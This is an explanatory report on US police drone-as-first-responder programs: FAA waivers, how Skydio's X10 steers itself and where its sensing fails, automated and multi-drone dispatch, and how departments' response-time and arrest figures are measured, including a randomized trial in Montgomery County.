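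Schools and universities are well represented among the holders, which include the police departments of the University of Florida and two Texas school districts, Dallas and Pharr-San Juan-Alamo. Nine of the 35 entries in the "other" group belong to state prison agencies, including those of Arizona, New York, Tennessee and Virginia. Some entries name only a city, such as Gatlinburg, Tennessee, and not the department that will fly the drones.

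Several federal agencies also hold waivers, including the Federal Air Marshal Service, the US Army's criminal investigators and the Nevada office of the National Nuclear Security Administration. DroneXL also found the Naval Criminal Investigative Service on EFF's list.

A few holders are not obviously first responders. The FAA has issued waivers to Omaha's public power utility and, in Florida, to the Venice utilities department and the Lee County Mosquito Control District. These bodies may hold a similar waiver that Skydio describes for government agencies whose main work is not public safety. If so, the FAA lists both kinds in the same register, and the total is slightly higher than the number of public safety agencies with waivers.

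#### Where they are

California had 38 of the 350 entries, Texas 28, New York 24 and Florida 20. Together these states had 31 percent, close to their share of the US population, so the waivers are not disproportionately concentrated in a few states. California requires police to publish a policy and get local approval before they acquire drones, yet its share of the entries is still close to its share of the population. The other entries range from Maine to Hawaii, and Puerto Rico's police also have a waiver.

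Big-city departments are a minority of the holders. New York State's 24 entries include the police of Ogden, Corning and Old Westbury, the Niagara County sheriff, and several fire and emergency management offices. A village can meet the FAA's conditions for low flights with the same equipment as a city.

### How many have a working program

Neither record shows whether an agency has a drone or has started a DFR program, and neither can show how much of the flying an agency leaves to software.

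Bellingham, Washington, shows that a department can hold a waiver for some time before its program begins. The city's police were on the FAA's register by August 21, 2026. Their waiver was number 207 in the 2026 series, which suggests that the FAA issued it in the first few months of the year. Police1's *Wash. PD deploys DFR program with assistance from state grant* (2026) reported in October that the department had deployed its program. Until then, Bellingham would have counted as one of Ludwig's hundreds of departments, though it may not have sent a drone to any 911 calls.

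Nobody has published a reliable national count of working programs. CJTTEC's figure of "several dozen" dates from 2024, before the new process. Flock Safety's count of 85 police customers is more recent, but it covers only one company, and an agency can sign a contract months before its first flight. Fire departments add to the total. FireRescue1's *CPSE report examines Drone as First Responder program adoption* (2026) describes a July report on accredited fire departments that already run DFR programs and use the live video to adjust what they send.

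The number of flights gives a rough estimate of the number of programs. Axon, which makes Tasers and sells a DFR system, told shareholders in early 2026 that a DFR mission launches about every 30 seconds in the United States, or about 2,880 times a day, DroneXL reported. Chula Vista's total rose from about 15,000 missions in August 2023 to more than 25,000 by July 2026, so it averaged at least nine a day. If every program flew that often, there would be about 300 programs.

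This is a weak basis for a count. Axon benefits from making the market look large, and DroneXL does not explain how the company made its estimate. A town with one dock probably flies much less than Chula Vista, which would raise the estimated number of programs, while a few very busy cities would lower it. Still, a few hundred programs is a reasonable guess for early 2026, when the FAA had issued more than 1,100 waivers under the new process. By those figures, roughly three in four waivers had not yet led to a working program. The number of waivers has about doubled since then, and no comparable estimate exists for the fall.

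Some programs are also missing from the records because they fly only within sight, as Clovis did, or under Part 107 or an older Part 91 approval. Subtracting the number of programs from the number of waivers would therefore give the wrong answer even if both counts were correct.

EFF reads a waiver as a sign of strong interest, which may be fair for a department that has chosen a vendor and asked its council for money. Other departments may hold one as a precaution. The records would be far more informative if the FAA asked holders once a year whether they had used their waivers.

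### When the first waivers expire

The earliest waivers under the new process run out in the spring of 2029. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Chula Vista, for instance, allows the police to fly until June 30 of that year. DroneXL expects each renewal to take place in front of a community that has seen how its police used the drones. Whether residents are involved depends on local rules, because the FAA requires no public hearing for a waiver. Agencies that receive a second waiver before the first expires will have longer. A waiver from the fall of 2026, like the one Boston's fire department received, should last until the fall of 2030 unless the FAA cancels it or the final version of Part 108 changes the rules first.

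## How the drones steer themselves, and where they fail

The FAA's records don't show how much of a flight software handles, so the best public evidence comes from the drones' manufacturers. The Skydio X10 is a useful example because police in New York, San Francisco, Las Vegas and many smaller places fly it, and because Skydio describes it frankly and at length in its manuals. In the July 2026 manual for the dock-launched version, Skydio (2026) explains what the drone does by itself and what the pilot still has to do.

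"Navigate with AI" can mean deciding whether to launch a drone, following a route, avoiding obstacles, or keeping clear of other aircraft. The X10's software handles most of the route following and obstacle avoidance, but much less of the other two tasks.

| Task | What software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a route | Plans a path around terrain, buildings and restricted zones | Picks the destination and checks for temporary flight restrictions |
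| Avoiding obstacles | Steers around fixed objects that the cameras detect | Watches for wires, thin branches and anything that moves |
| Avoiding aircraft | Displays aircraft that broadcast their position and sounds an alert | Moves the drone out of the way |
| Deciding whether to fly | Fills in the address and, in some systems, summarizes the 911 call | Confirms the launch, in most programs |

*The division of work on a dock-based Skydio X10 in 2026.*

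### Choosing a route

The pilot finds an address on a map, right-clicks it and selects "Fly Here". The drone climbs or descends to a preset height and sets off at 36 miles per hour, or up to 45 if the pilot raises the speed. The pilot can't steer by hand during the trip, so Lipton's remark that "the human increasingly is not flying the drone" is literally true here. They can still turn the camera in any direction, and they can stop the drone with one key and then resume the trip or take over. The pilot gets manual control back when the drone arrives.

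A program called Pathfinder uses stored terrain data, three-dimensional models of buildings, the department's own no-fly zones and the FAA's facility maps to plan a short route at a constant height above the ground. If the ground rises by 100 feet, the drone climbs 100 feet, which helps a department stay within a waiver limit measured from the ground. Pathfinder runs on the drone itself, so the drone can finish its trip or return to the dock even if it loses its connection to the pilot.

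Pathfinder depends on accurate maps. Skydio updates the terrain and building data every 6 to 12 months and tells departments to mark construction sites and new tall buildings themselves. Pathfinder doesn't route around wires or antennas. Its maps reach about three miles from the dock in every direction, an area of about 36 square miles. A drone that has to return from beyond that area uses a simpler method called "Up and Over".

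People also have to keep the drone within the law. Pathfinder doesn't include temporary flight restrictions, which the FAA might impose around a wildfire or a presidential visit, so the pilot has to check for them. A department's administrator can also switch off Pathfinder's enforcement of the FAA's facility maps. Skydio promises on a product page about its autonomy software that if a department has approval for 200 feet, "Autonomous flights never exceed it." But the manual holds pilots responsible for staying below their waiver's limit and warns that the drone may enforce height limits less accurately where terrain data are poor.

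### Detecting obstacles

The drone also needs to detect obstacles as it flies, because no stored map includes a crane that arrived that morning. The X10 has six navigation cameras, three on top and three underneath. Each has a 200-degree field of view, according to the June 2024 edition of Skydio's manual (2024). The views overlap, so at least two cameras photograph most nearby objects from slightly different positions.

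Software can work out an object's distance from those two positions, much as people judge depth with two eyes. It finds the same point in both images and measures how far the point has shifted between them. For a simple pair of cameras, the distance is

Z = f × B / d

where f is the focal length of the lens in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras, and d is the shift in pixels. The mathematics for very wide lenses is messier, but the principle is the same. An object twice as far away shifts half as much, so a small error in matching the images produces a much larger error in distance. This is one reason such systems work only at short range. Skydio gives the X10's sensing range as 20 meters.

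The software combines these distances into a three-dimensional map of the drone's surroundings and keeps updating it. If the planned path or a pilot's command would take the drone too close to an obstacle, the drone steers around it or stops. By default, it stays about 26 inches from obstacles. Pilots can reduce the margin to 11 or 4 inches, or turn avoidance off.

The X10 covers 20 meters in only 1.25 seconds at 36 miles per hour and in one second at 45. In 2024, Skydio capped the drone's speed at 36 miles per hour when obstacle avoidance was on. It now allows 45 on automated trips, though it may also have improved the sensing since then.

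### Keeping its position without GPS

The drone also has to determine its position. GPS is usually accurate to within about a meter, but tall buildings can block or reflect the satellite signals. The X10 can instead use visual-inertial odometry, which combines camera images with readings from motion sensors. The software follows fixed details, such as the corner of a window, from one image to the next. If they all shift left by the amount that a one-meter move to the right would cause, and the motion sensor readings match, the drone has moved one meter to the right.

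Skydio says visual navigation holds a hovering drone within 10 centimeters of its position, compared with a meter for GPS. The cameras need visible detail and work best near the ground. A pilot who has lost visual navigation has the best chance of recovering it below about 60 feet. At high altitudes the drone relies on GPS, which tends to be strongest in open sky.

If both fail, the drone enters what Skydio calls Attitude Mode. It holds its height using air pressure but drifts with the wind, and it no longer avoids obstacles. By default, it starts an emergency landing wherever it is if the pilot doesn't touch the joysticks for five seconds, according to the 2024 manual. This is more serious for a pilot at a desk than for one nearby, who can at least see which way the drone is drifting.

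### Following a person or a car

At the scene the pilot can fly by hand or use Shadow, a tracking feature that Skydio still labels a beta version. When the pilot moves the cursor over the live video, boxes appear around people and vehicles. The pilot chooses a subject by clicking its box, which locks the camera onto that subject while the pilot continues to fly. If the pilot also turns on "Follow", the drone moves with the subject, keeping roughly the height and viewing distance it had at the start.

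Skydio first developed this ability so its drones could film athletes and hobbyists. In a 2018 article about the R1, the company's early "selfie drone", MIT News described a neural network that told people apart by features such as clothing and size. With these features, the software can find the same person in the next image without identifying them.

The method's weaknesses matter more in police work than in sports videos. When a subject disappears behind a building or a tree, Shadow spends about five seconds predicting where they will reappear, assuming they keep moving at a steady speed. The prediction can fail if the person stops or doubles back. Skydio also warns that the software may jump to a similar-looking subject during those seconds. If nobody in the control room notices, officers could stop the wrong person. Mistakes are more likely when the drone is directly overhead, and tracking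 may be worse with the thermal camera or in poor light.

Shadow relies on the drone's cameras to avoid obstacles and doesn't use Pathfinder's maps. It won't follow anyone from below 60 feet. If it detects something in the way, the drone may stop and hover with its camera still pointed at the subject. Skydio says on its product page that Shadow keeps its lock "more reliably than manual piloting", but cites no test.

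### Which parts are AI

Skydio uses "AI" to mean the whole system, which combines trained neural networks with conventional calculation. Public evidence about which parts use neural networks is patchy. In a February 2021 article about Skydio's earlier drones, Qualcomm's *Developers* counted nine deep neural networks on board. A Skydio job advertisement for a deep learning engineer lists depth estimation, recognizing and tracking objects, mapping and path planning among the problems to work on. These are areas the company is working on, so the X10 may not have neural networks for all of them.

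Recognizing people and vehicles almost certainly depends on neural networks, because no conventional method does it nearly as well. Depth estimation probably uses them too, at least to match points between images. Route planning may not use them. Car navigation systems found short paths across maps with forbidden areas without neural networks, and Skydio's description of Pathfinder fits that approach. Fixed rules are enough for climbing to a preset height, stopping at the edge of a no-fly zone and sounding an alarm when an aircraft comes within a set distance.

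Ludwig's phrase "navigate with AI" is therefore fair for the X10 if "AI" means neural networks that help the drone interpret its surroundings. No single AI flies the whole mission, though Skydio's researchers have tried something closer to that. *Imitation Learning in the Wild*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI about an older Skydio drone, describes separate models that mapped the surroundings, locked onto a target, predicted its path and planned the drone's own. The rule-based autopilot had trouble picking out small branches and telephone wires from a distance, so at high speed the drone sometimes had to dodge at the last moment.

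The researchers wanted to replace this system with one neural network. They first trained it to copy the autopilot's actions on recorded flights, but it did not learn to handle obstacles such as branches. Open sky has many safe paths, so copying one teaches a network little about what to avoid. The researchers then scored the network with the autopilot's measure of a good path and penalized mistakes more heavily in cluttered places. With three hours of training data, it could follow a target through light woodland. The network was a prototype with no release date, so the result doesn't show that the X10 works this way.

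Skydio's claims about autonomy have also been broader than its instructions to pilots. Adam Bry, its chief executive, told MIT News in 2018 that the R1 was like a driverless car with "level-four autonomy". At that level, the second-highest, a car can drive itself within set conditions without a human ready to take over. Eight years later, Skydio still tells pilots in its manual that its autonomy "does not replace responsible piloting of the drone".

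### What the cameras miss

In the July 2026 manual for the X10, Skydio (2026) warns pilots not to fly around thin branches, telephone or power lines, ropes, netting, chain link fences or anything else less than half an inch thick. The warranty doesn't cover crashes into them. Windows, mirrors and still water can also impair obstacle avoidance, and a low sun can temporarily blind the cameras.

These failures follow from the way the drone measures distance. A wire may fill only a pixel or two of an image, and one stretch of it looks like the next, so software can easily match the wrong points. A mirror or a clean window can show a reflected scene that seems to lie well behind the glass.

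The drone avoids only stationary obstacles. Skydio says the drone may fail to avoid cars, people, animals, other drones and crewed aircraft. It can still follow a moving car, because following only requires the software to keep the car in view. To avoid a car, the drone would have to predict where the car was going and get out of the way in time.

Skydio (2021) gave much the same warnings about wires, thin branches and moving objects in its guide to the X2, the X10's predecessor. The company's product page now says that its drones avoid obstacles "as small as a ½-inch wire", so "anyone can fly with confidence". That can be true of a half-inch cable in good light, but many overhead wires are thinner, and in the manual Skydio tells pilots to stay away from telephone and power lines altogether.

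Ordinary street wires hang well below 200 feet, so a drone on its way to a call usually passes far above them. The risk of hitting one increases when a pilot descends for a closer look. Obstacle avoidance is always off during takeoff and landing. Cell antennas on police rooftops can make the X10's cameras fail, and Skydio tells pilots to keep at least 10 feet away from them.

#### Darkness and rain

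The cameras need light, so the X10 can't avoid obstacles in the dark unless it carries NightSense, a pair of lamps that illuminate its surroundings with visible or infrared light. With the lamps on, the drone's top speed drops from 45 miles per hour to 18.

Whether to use NightSense is an awkward choice for a program promoted for its speed. At top speed, a drone takes about 2 minutes 40 seconds to fly two miles without NightSense and 6 minutes 40 seconds with it. Skydio lets administrators set the lamps to switch off automatically once the drone reaches its travel height. This is reasonable over low houses, where there is little to hit at 200 feet, but the drone then depends on GPS and Pathfinder's stored maps for that part of the trip.

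In rain, pilots have to turn off obstacle avoidance, day or night, and can't use NightSense. The X10 can still fly in light to moderate rain, but without protection against collisions. Skydio's claim that the X10 flies "fully autonomously at night" therefore holds only in dry weather, with the right lamps and at low speed.

### Keeping clear of aircraft

Most departments with waivers avoid aircraft by flying low and using ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions. The X10 receives these broadcasts and shows nearby aircraft on the pilot's map. According to a Skydio help page, the handheld controller by default alerts the pilot when an aircraft comes within half a nautical mile horizontally and 500 feet vertically. The pilot hears a beep and the word "Traffic". It is then up to the pilot to descend below 200 feet or move within 50 feet of a building.

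The default setting, half a nautical mile, leaves a high-flying drone little time to descend. A helicopter at 120 knots covers that distance in 15 seconds. The X10 also needs 15 seconds to drop from 400 feet to 200 at the maximum descent rate in the 2024 manual, about 9 miles per hour. If the helicopter were heading straight for the drone, the drone's pilot would have to start the descent immediately. The widest setting, 1.5 nautical miles, gives 45 seconds. A drone already at 200 feet has less need to move.

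Skydio's product page says that if a collision becomes imminent, its airspace system "maneuvers the aircraft away automatically", but the July manual makes the pilot responsible for that maneuver. The page may describe a newer feature or one that needs extra equipment, but a pilot who follows the manual can't count on the drone to move away by itself.

A department needs detect-and-avoid equipment, such as the radar and optical sensors in Campbell's experimental waiver, to spot aircraft that don't broadcast. Skydio calls such aircraft rare. Radar measures the echo of its own radio signal, so it works in the dark and doesn't need the aircraft to transmit anything. Optical systems look for aircraft in camera images, so they depend more on visibility. Both can pick up birds, so software has to sort real aircraft from false alarms.

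The sensors can also be on the ground, as with the Casia G, an optical system made by uAvionix. Defense Advancement, a trade site, describes how uAvionix and the software company Aloft combined it with a network of ADS-B receivers, so that a police department could see aircraft that broadcast their position and aircraft that don't on one display. A ground station covers only the airspace it can observe, so a department that wants to fly at 400 feet across a whole city may need several. The pilot or the drone still has to avoid any aircraft the display shows.

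Avoiding other drones is harder still, because small drones generally don't broadcast ADS-B. Skydio has a beta feature that makes an X10 pause for up to 10 or 15 seconds to let another pass. It works only between drones from the same organization and site, with at most six docks per site. The pilot has to avoid any other drone, such as a hobbyist's or one from the next town's police.

### Deciding whether to launch

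Companies' descriptions of automatic dispatch are hard to reconcile. Motorola Solutions, which sells dispatch software, says agencies can set drones to launch "the moment a high-priority 9-1-1 call is entered". DroneDJ (2026) reported in February that Skydio's dispatch software, DFR Command, could launch drones automatically in response to gunshot alerts, sometimes before anyone had called 911.

Skydio's own descriptions include a person in the launch process. On its DFR Command page, Skydio says the location is already filled in and tells the operator to "Confirm the launch". On a page about connections to other alert systems, it says alerts give "an authorized pilot" the location and details of the incident. "Automatic" may therefore often mean that software prepares the flight and a person approves it. None of these descriptions shows how many departments have removed the person entirely,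 and CJTTEC and Werner both treated that as a future step.

A fully automatic launch wouldn't need AI, just a rule such as "if the call is a shooting and a drone is free, launch." The X10's dock already blocks a launch when the battery is too low for a safe mission. The dock also has wind and rain sensors, whose readings the pilot should check before takeoff.

AI plays a larger part in informing the pilot. Police in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, use a product called Prepared, which transcribes 911 calls live and summarizes them with AI. Skydio says a drone there is now in the air within 10 seconds of the call, which is barely long enough for a caller to give an address and say what is wrong. If that figure is right, the pilot can't weigh the call very carefully before takeoff, and the more meaningful decision may be whether to turn the drone around after learning more.

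Flock Safety, one of Skydio's main rivals, offers something similar. In April 2025, Firehouse's *Flock 911 Aerodome Prompts Drone Launches During 9-1-1 Calls* described a system that lets pilots launch a drone during a live call "without waiting for dispatch input". Pilots could already launch in response to a license plate alert. The software marks the caller's location on the flight screen to help the pilot "navigate to the incident", so in this account too, a pilot decides to launch and directs the drone.

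#### Language models as dispatchers

Researchers are studying whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could do more of this work. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (Han, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on fleets of drones for delivery, inspection, emergencies and other uses. In the simplest design it describes, a language model turns a plain-language request into a list of tasks. Conventional software then assigns drones, plans routes and sets the schedule, and separate checks test the plan. Other designs let one central system assign every drone at once, let drones bid for tasks among themselves, or divide a large mission into smaller problems.

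Han and colleagues write the problem as one of minimizing a total cost, J. In words, their formula is

J = λ₁ × time + λ₂ × energy + λ₃ × delay + λ₄ × risk + λ₅ × communication + λ₆ × privacy loss − λ₇ × quality of service

Each λ is a weight that reflects how much the operator cares about that item. The solution must also respect limits such as each drone's top speed and a minimum distance between drones. The weights are a policy choice. If a police department set the privacy weight to zero, the software would route a drone over backyards whenever that saved time.

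Han and colleagues think that a language model can interpret what a person wants and explain the resulting plan, but that specialized software has to guarantee that the drones can fly it. They list invented information, slow responses and privacy among the unsolved problems. A wrong guess about what a caller meant could send a drone to the wrong place even if every later calculation were correct.

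### One pilot, several drones

In September 2025, the FAA let the Las Vegas police have one pilot supervise up to four X10s at once. It gave the New York Power Authority a similar approval in January 2026. *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* (Player and Stoltz, 2026) reports that in March the FAA created a faster process for public safety agencies and approved 12 more. The 12 include the police of New York City, San Francisco, Omaha, Brookhaven and Redmond, and two sheriff's offices. Player and Stoltz both work on regulation for Skydio, which helped agencies get the approvals.

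They describe two main uses. A pilot can send a fresh drone to a long incident while the first flies home to recharge. If a second call comes in as the first is ending, the pilot can immediately send another drone and let software bring the first one back. The pilot sees every drone on one map, with a video feed for each, and can switch any drone to manual control with a click. One command can make all the drones pause, descend or return, for instance if a helicopter approaches.

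Player and Stoltz say the FAA's central question was how one person could supervise several aircraft "without decreasing safety". They answer that software does the flying, so the pilot's job becomes "orchestration". This is persuasive for the two uses they describe, where only one drone needs close attention, but less so when two drones are over two live incidents. Steering is then a small part of the work, since someone also has to study the video and tell officers what it shows. Miami Beach divides that work between two people.

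Research on human control of robots offers a simple way to think about this, called fan-out. If a robot needs a person's attention for a time I and can then manage alone for a time N, one person can handle about

(N + I) / I

robots. A drone that needs 30 seconds of attention and then flies safely alone for 90 gives a fan-out of four. A drone over an armed suspect may need attention all the time, so N is close to zero and the fan-out is close to one. The formula is optimistic, because it assumes that the drones take turns needing help. A lost radio link or a low helicopter can affect all four at once.

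Player and Stoltz give no measurements of pilots' errors or reaction times. DroneXL noted that the announcement did not include the waivers' specific conditions, so outsiders could not judge from it how the FAA had tested the argument. In a report for an FAA research program, the contractor Tempest Droneworx compares the pilot to an air traffic controller and says that its software exceeds existing levels of safety. The company is assessing its own product, and the comparison is flawed because each aircraft a controller directs normally has its own pilot.

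One pilot may rarely have four drones in the air. DroneXL reports that the Las Vegas police made more than 10,000 drone flights in 2025, more than any other US police agency. That is about 27 a day. Even if every flight lasted 40 minutes, the most Skydio claims for the X10's battery, the average number of drones in the air would be less than one. Calls cluster at busy times, so two or three drones must be flying at once across the city fairly often. But the main saving probably comes from not needing a separate pilot waiting for each dock.

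The practice is still new. In a webinar after the approvals, Skydio said that the feature was live and reaching agencies. Each agency needs its own waiver to use it. Charlton wrote in *Multi-Drone Operations*, another Skydio article, that most programs still followed the pattern "one drone, one remote pilot, one call".

The FAA has allowed private companies more drones per pilot. Sunflower Labs (2026), a maker of security drones, announced in May that the FAA would let one pilot fly six. In July, the FAA gave Skydio itself a waiver for up to 20. Under Skydio's waiver, the drones must normally follow preplanned routes within a site's boundaries, and they may pass over people but not hover above them. Each drone also needs an independent system that can bring it down safely if the main controls fail. Police drones fly to wherever a call comes from and often hover over people there, so Skydio's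 waiver is weak evidence that police pilots could safely manage more than four.

### Crashes, near misses and outside tests

A manual can show how a drone might crash, but not how often it does. Skydio's figures for sensing range, obstacle margins and tracking come from the company, which has a strong interest in making the X10 look capable. It also has a legal interest in warning about every possible danger, so its long list of warnings doesn't show that the drone is unreliable.

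SAE International's *Virginia Tech Experts Accelerate Skydio Drone Flights Over People and Vehicles* (2026) describes how Virginia Tech helped Skydio test an X10 with a parachute and show that it meets the FAA's safety rules for such flights. The FAA accepted Skydio's declaration of compliance in January 2026. The testing addressed the risk to people below when a drone falls, but not how well the drone avoids wires, follows the right person or stays away from helicopters.

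The FAA can better measure those risks because its waivers require incident reports and flight-time records. Dividing incidents by hours flown would give rates that cities could compare across drone models and between day and night. The rates would probably still be too low. An X10 that hits something tries to stabilize itself and keep flying, so a pilot several miles away might not notice a light collision. People on the ground also can't easily report a near miss with a helicopter if neither the drone nor its pilot detected it.

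## Response times, arrests and cost: police figures and comparison studies

Police departments publish far more data on drone response times than on crash rates. Chula Vista has the longest record. Chula Vista Police Department's *A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service in Chula Vista* (2020) reports that drones assisted in 322 arrests over about 2,500 calls and made a patrol car unnecessary on 589 of them. By 2024 the totals had reached more than 20,000 calls and 3,038 assisted arrests, according to Government Technology's *Drone Cops*, an analysis of the city's public data. Drones reached the most urgent calls in about 3.5 minutes that year, while patrol cars took nearly 8.

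Many of the other figures come from companies that sell the drones. Skydio published the results for Lakewood, Colorado, in *Drone as First Responder in action* and a figure for Los Angeles in *Los Angeles Police Department's DFR pilot program delivers strong results*. BRINC, another drone maker, wrote the National League of Cities' *Policing Smarter From Above* (2026), which covers Schenectady, New York. The City of Bloomington, Minnesota, published the results of its own two-week trial. The FAA quoted Brandon Karr, a former officer who started the drone program in Pearland, Texas. CJTTEC collected figures from Brookhaven.

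| Department | Flights or calls | Drone arrived first | No officer needed | Arrests assisted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chula Vista, to 2020 | About 2,500 calls | – | 24% | 322 | Chula Vista Police Department |
| Brookhaven, 2024 | Over 1,700 calls | 72% | – | – | CJTTEC |
| Lakewood, 11 weeks in 2025 | 590 flights | 77% | 38% | 59 | Skydio |
| Schenectady, to June 2026 | 1,529 flights | 57% | 33% | 84 | National League of Cities |
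| Bloomington, two weeks | 396 calls | 47% | – | – | City of Bloomington |
| Pearland | – | – | 24–25% | – | FAA |
| Los Angeles pilot program | – | 73% | – | – | Skydio |

*The shares of calls without an officer in Chula Vista and Schenectady are worked out from the totals.*

### When the clock starts

Published response times for Chula Vista's drones range from a minute and a half to five minutes. The City of Chula Vista reports an average of 110 seconds, or 93 seconds when the drone arrives before patrol. Government Technology's figure for urgent calls is about twice as long. Axios reports an average of four to five minutes for 911 calls, compared with six to nine minutes for officers. The shorter times are probably measured from takeoff or the decision to launch, and the longer ones from when the call came in.

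In Montgomery County, Maryland, police drones answered 541 calls in their first six months and arrived in just over a minute on average, according to WTOP's *Drones by the numbers* (2024). NationGraph's *A Police Drone Can Reach a 911 Call in 64 Seconds* compares the county's 64-second average with a national average of about 7 minutes for a patrol car, which makes the drone look almost seven times as fast. A county trial after those six months timed both drones and officers from the call. The median was 4.6 minutes for drones and 12.3 minutes for officers, so the drones were less than three times as fast, but their lead was 7.7 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes in NationGraph's comparison.

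Skydio says that drones in Redmond reach top-priority calls in 88 seconds, 48 percent faster than officers. If that means 48 percent less time, officers take just under three minutes on average. Officers in a small city might arrive that quickly after being dispatched, but they are unlikely to arrive within three minutes of the start of a 911 call.

Response times also depend on what counts as a response. A pilot program in Oceanside, California, cut response times for top-priority calls by half, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026). If that figure counts the drone's arrival as the response, an officer who could break up a fight may still take as long as before to get there.

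### Calls closed without an officer

When a drone operator can see that nothing is wrong, or that the person has left, the department may close the call without sending anyone. Departments report the percentage of calls closed this way, but often don't make clear which calls they counted in the total. Skydio writes that Lakewood's drone was first on the scene 77 percent of the time, and that 38 percent of "those calls for service" ended without a patrol response. If "those calls" are the ones where the drone arrived first, the 38 percent equals about 29 percent of all flights.

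Schenectady's police count 868 flights on which the drone arrived first and 497 calls that never required a ground unit. A drone is automatically first when no officer comes. If the 868 include the 497, the drone arrived before a patrol car on 371 of the remaining 1,032 flights, or 36 percent, below the 57 percent that BRINC advertises.

Skydio quotes Redmond's police chief, Darrell Lowe, as saying that the program "reduced ground response by 25%". Elsewhere on the same page, the company says that when drones arrive at a scene, the department can cancel the officers' trip 25 percent of the time. The second claim implies a much smaller reduction, because drones go to only some calls. In 2023, Chula Vista's drones answered 4,600 calls, 5 percent of the department's total. DroneXL says they clear about one in five of their calls without a patrol unit. At that rate, officers had about 920 fewer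 calls to attend that year, or 1 percent of the total.

"Assisted" arrests are even harder to interpret, because the drone may have found a hiding suspect or only filmed officers who had already caught him. Lakewood reports one such arrest for every 10 flights and Schenectady one for every 18. The departments may send drones to different calls or define assistance differently.

### How many flights

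Skydio analyzed 1,779 flights from September 15 to November 14, 2024, in *The Modern DFR Deployment*, which it called the nation's first study of DFR operations. The agencies that flew them were in large cities, suburbs and rural counties, and all used Skydio's dispatch software. The most common calls were burglaries, thefts and robberies, followed by assaults, domestic disturbances and people threatening others with weapons. Skydio writes that drones arrived in less than two minutes and that officers caught "many" of the suspects, but it gives no number.

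The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether officers would have caught fewer suspects without drones. It is more useful as a description of how the drones were flown. About 28 percent of the 1,779 flights relieved a drone that was already at the scene, usually because its battery was running down, which leaves only about 1,280 first responses. Departments that report flights will therefore seem to answer many more calls than departments that report calls.

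In departments that fly around the clock, 58 percent of flights took place between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m., only modestly more than the 50 percent expected if flights were spread evenly over the day. Skydio concludes that "the biggest value is overnight" and goes on to promote NightSense, its system for flying in the dark.

Axon's national estimate of one mission every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, gives a yearly total of

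2,880 × 365 = 1,051,200

That is about a hundred times the roughly 10,000 flights the Las Vegas police made in 2025. If Axon counted relief flights as missions, and those flights were as common as in Skydio's study, the number of incidents would be closer to 750,000.

### Why these figures don't measure an effect

Suppose a department sends drones to 100 calls, and the operators close 25 of them without an officer. Without the drones, callers would have cancelled or dispatchers would have closed 10 of those 25 before a car was free. Officers would have driven to the other 15 and found nothing to do. The drones therefore saved 15 trips, although the department reports 25.

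In Chula Vista, according to Government Technology, drones are most likely to make an officer unnecessary on reports of disturbances and suspicious people and on requests for welfare checks. Disturbances often end by themselves, and suspicious people often walk away. To find out how many officer trips the drones saved, the department needs to know how many similar calls end without an officer when no drone responds.

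Response times have a similar problem, since drones go to selected calls. If a city had equal numbers of calls near the police station and far from it, and drones answered only the near ones while patrol cars answered the rest, the drones would have a shorter average response time even if both started from the station and travelled at the same speed.

| | Close calls | Distant calls | Published average |
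|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol car | 5 minutes | 11 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Drone | 2 minutes | None sent | 2 minutes |

The department can accurately report average response times of 2 minutes for drones and 8 minutes for patrol cars, which suggest that drones are 6 minutes faster, but on the calls that drones answered, they were 3 minutes faster. If the department instead sent drones mainly to neighborhoods that patrol cars are slow to reach, the averages would understate the drones' advantage.

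A drone counts as first on the scene whether it arrives ten seconds or ten minutes before officers, and arriving first does not necessarily change what happens next.

Cities still use this kind of evidence to expand programs. The Los Angeles Police Department created a permanent DFR unit on August 13, 2026, citing the successes of a 13-month pilot. Its public page about the unit lists shorter response times and better use of officers as goals but gives no measurements of either.

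### The Montgomery County trial

The best way to deal with selection bias is to randomize when drones fly. Scott Mourtgos, a University of South Carolina criminologist who spent 20 years as a Salt Lake City police officer, did this with the Montgomery County police. The university's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* describes the study as the world's first randomized controlled trial of drones as first responders.

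The first phase ran from December 2025 to April 2026 and included 652 drone deployments. Operators listened to live 911 calls and sent drones to high-priority ones, such as burglaries, assaults and missing persons. They could also phone the caller while watching the scene.

Half of the drones arrived within 4.6 minutes of the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for patrol units. When both a drone and a patrol unit responded, the drone arrived first nearly 74 percent of the time. Operators decided no officer was needed on 19.5 percent of deployments, or about 127.

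This is the strongest public evidence that drones reach emergencies sooner. The difference of almost eight minutes is too large to come from small timekeeping errors, but the drones' flight speed explains only part of it. Almost half of the drones arrived before the department had dispatched an officer, so some of their lead came from launching during the phone call and some from a shortage of officers to send. A county with plenty of free patrol cars would probably see a smaller difference.

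The university gives no margins of error. For the 19.5 percent, a rough one follows from the number of deployments:

1.96 × √(0.195 × 0.805 / 652) ≈ 0.03

The plausible range is therefore about 16.5 to 22.5 percent, which accounts only for chance variation in how often operators closed calls. It doesn't show how many of those calls would have ended without an officer anyway, a comparison that randomization makes possible. The university also doesn't explain whether calls, shifts or days were randomized, and that choice affects how precise the other results are.

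Response times reportedly improved even on calls where the police did not use drones. The university takes this as a sign that drones free patrol officers to reach other calls sooner, which would help people who need an officer in person. But 127 closed calls in five months is less than one a day, which seems too few to speed up policing across a large county. The effect may have been limited to the districts where drones fly, or drones may also have shortened the calls that officers did attend. The claim is hard to judge without knowing how much response times improved and over what area.

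An operator can also wrongly close a call. An officer at the door might notice an injury, or a frightened person in the next room, that a camera 200 feet up would miss. The published results include no check for this, such as how often the same person called again.

The trial provides little evidence about the flights that the new federal waivers allow, because Montgomery County ran the older kind of program, and a pilot on the roof had to keep the drone in sight at all times. Mourtgos is part of an application for federal money to study drones that launch from docks, which no randomized trial has yet covered.

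#### The study of time to clearance

Mourtgos and his colleagues have completed a second study, with a large urban police department that the university does not name. The study measures time to clearance, which runs from the officers' response to the end of the incident. The researchers also want to know whether drones reduce officers' workload, change how often officers use force, and save enough to justify the cost.

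A faster drone could shorten this time by showing officers where to go, or lengthen it by finding a suspect officers then have to arrest and book. A longer call is not necessarily worse, so the researchers will have to look at how calls ended as well as how long they took.

The university has not released the number of calls, a comparison or any results from this study. Mourtgos expected to publish in the summer of 2026, but neither study appears to have come out as a paper by early December. The Montgomery County figures are early findings from a university announcement.

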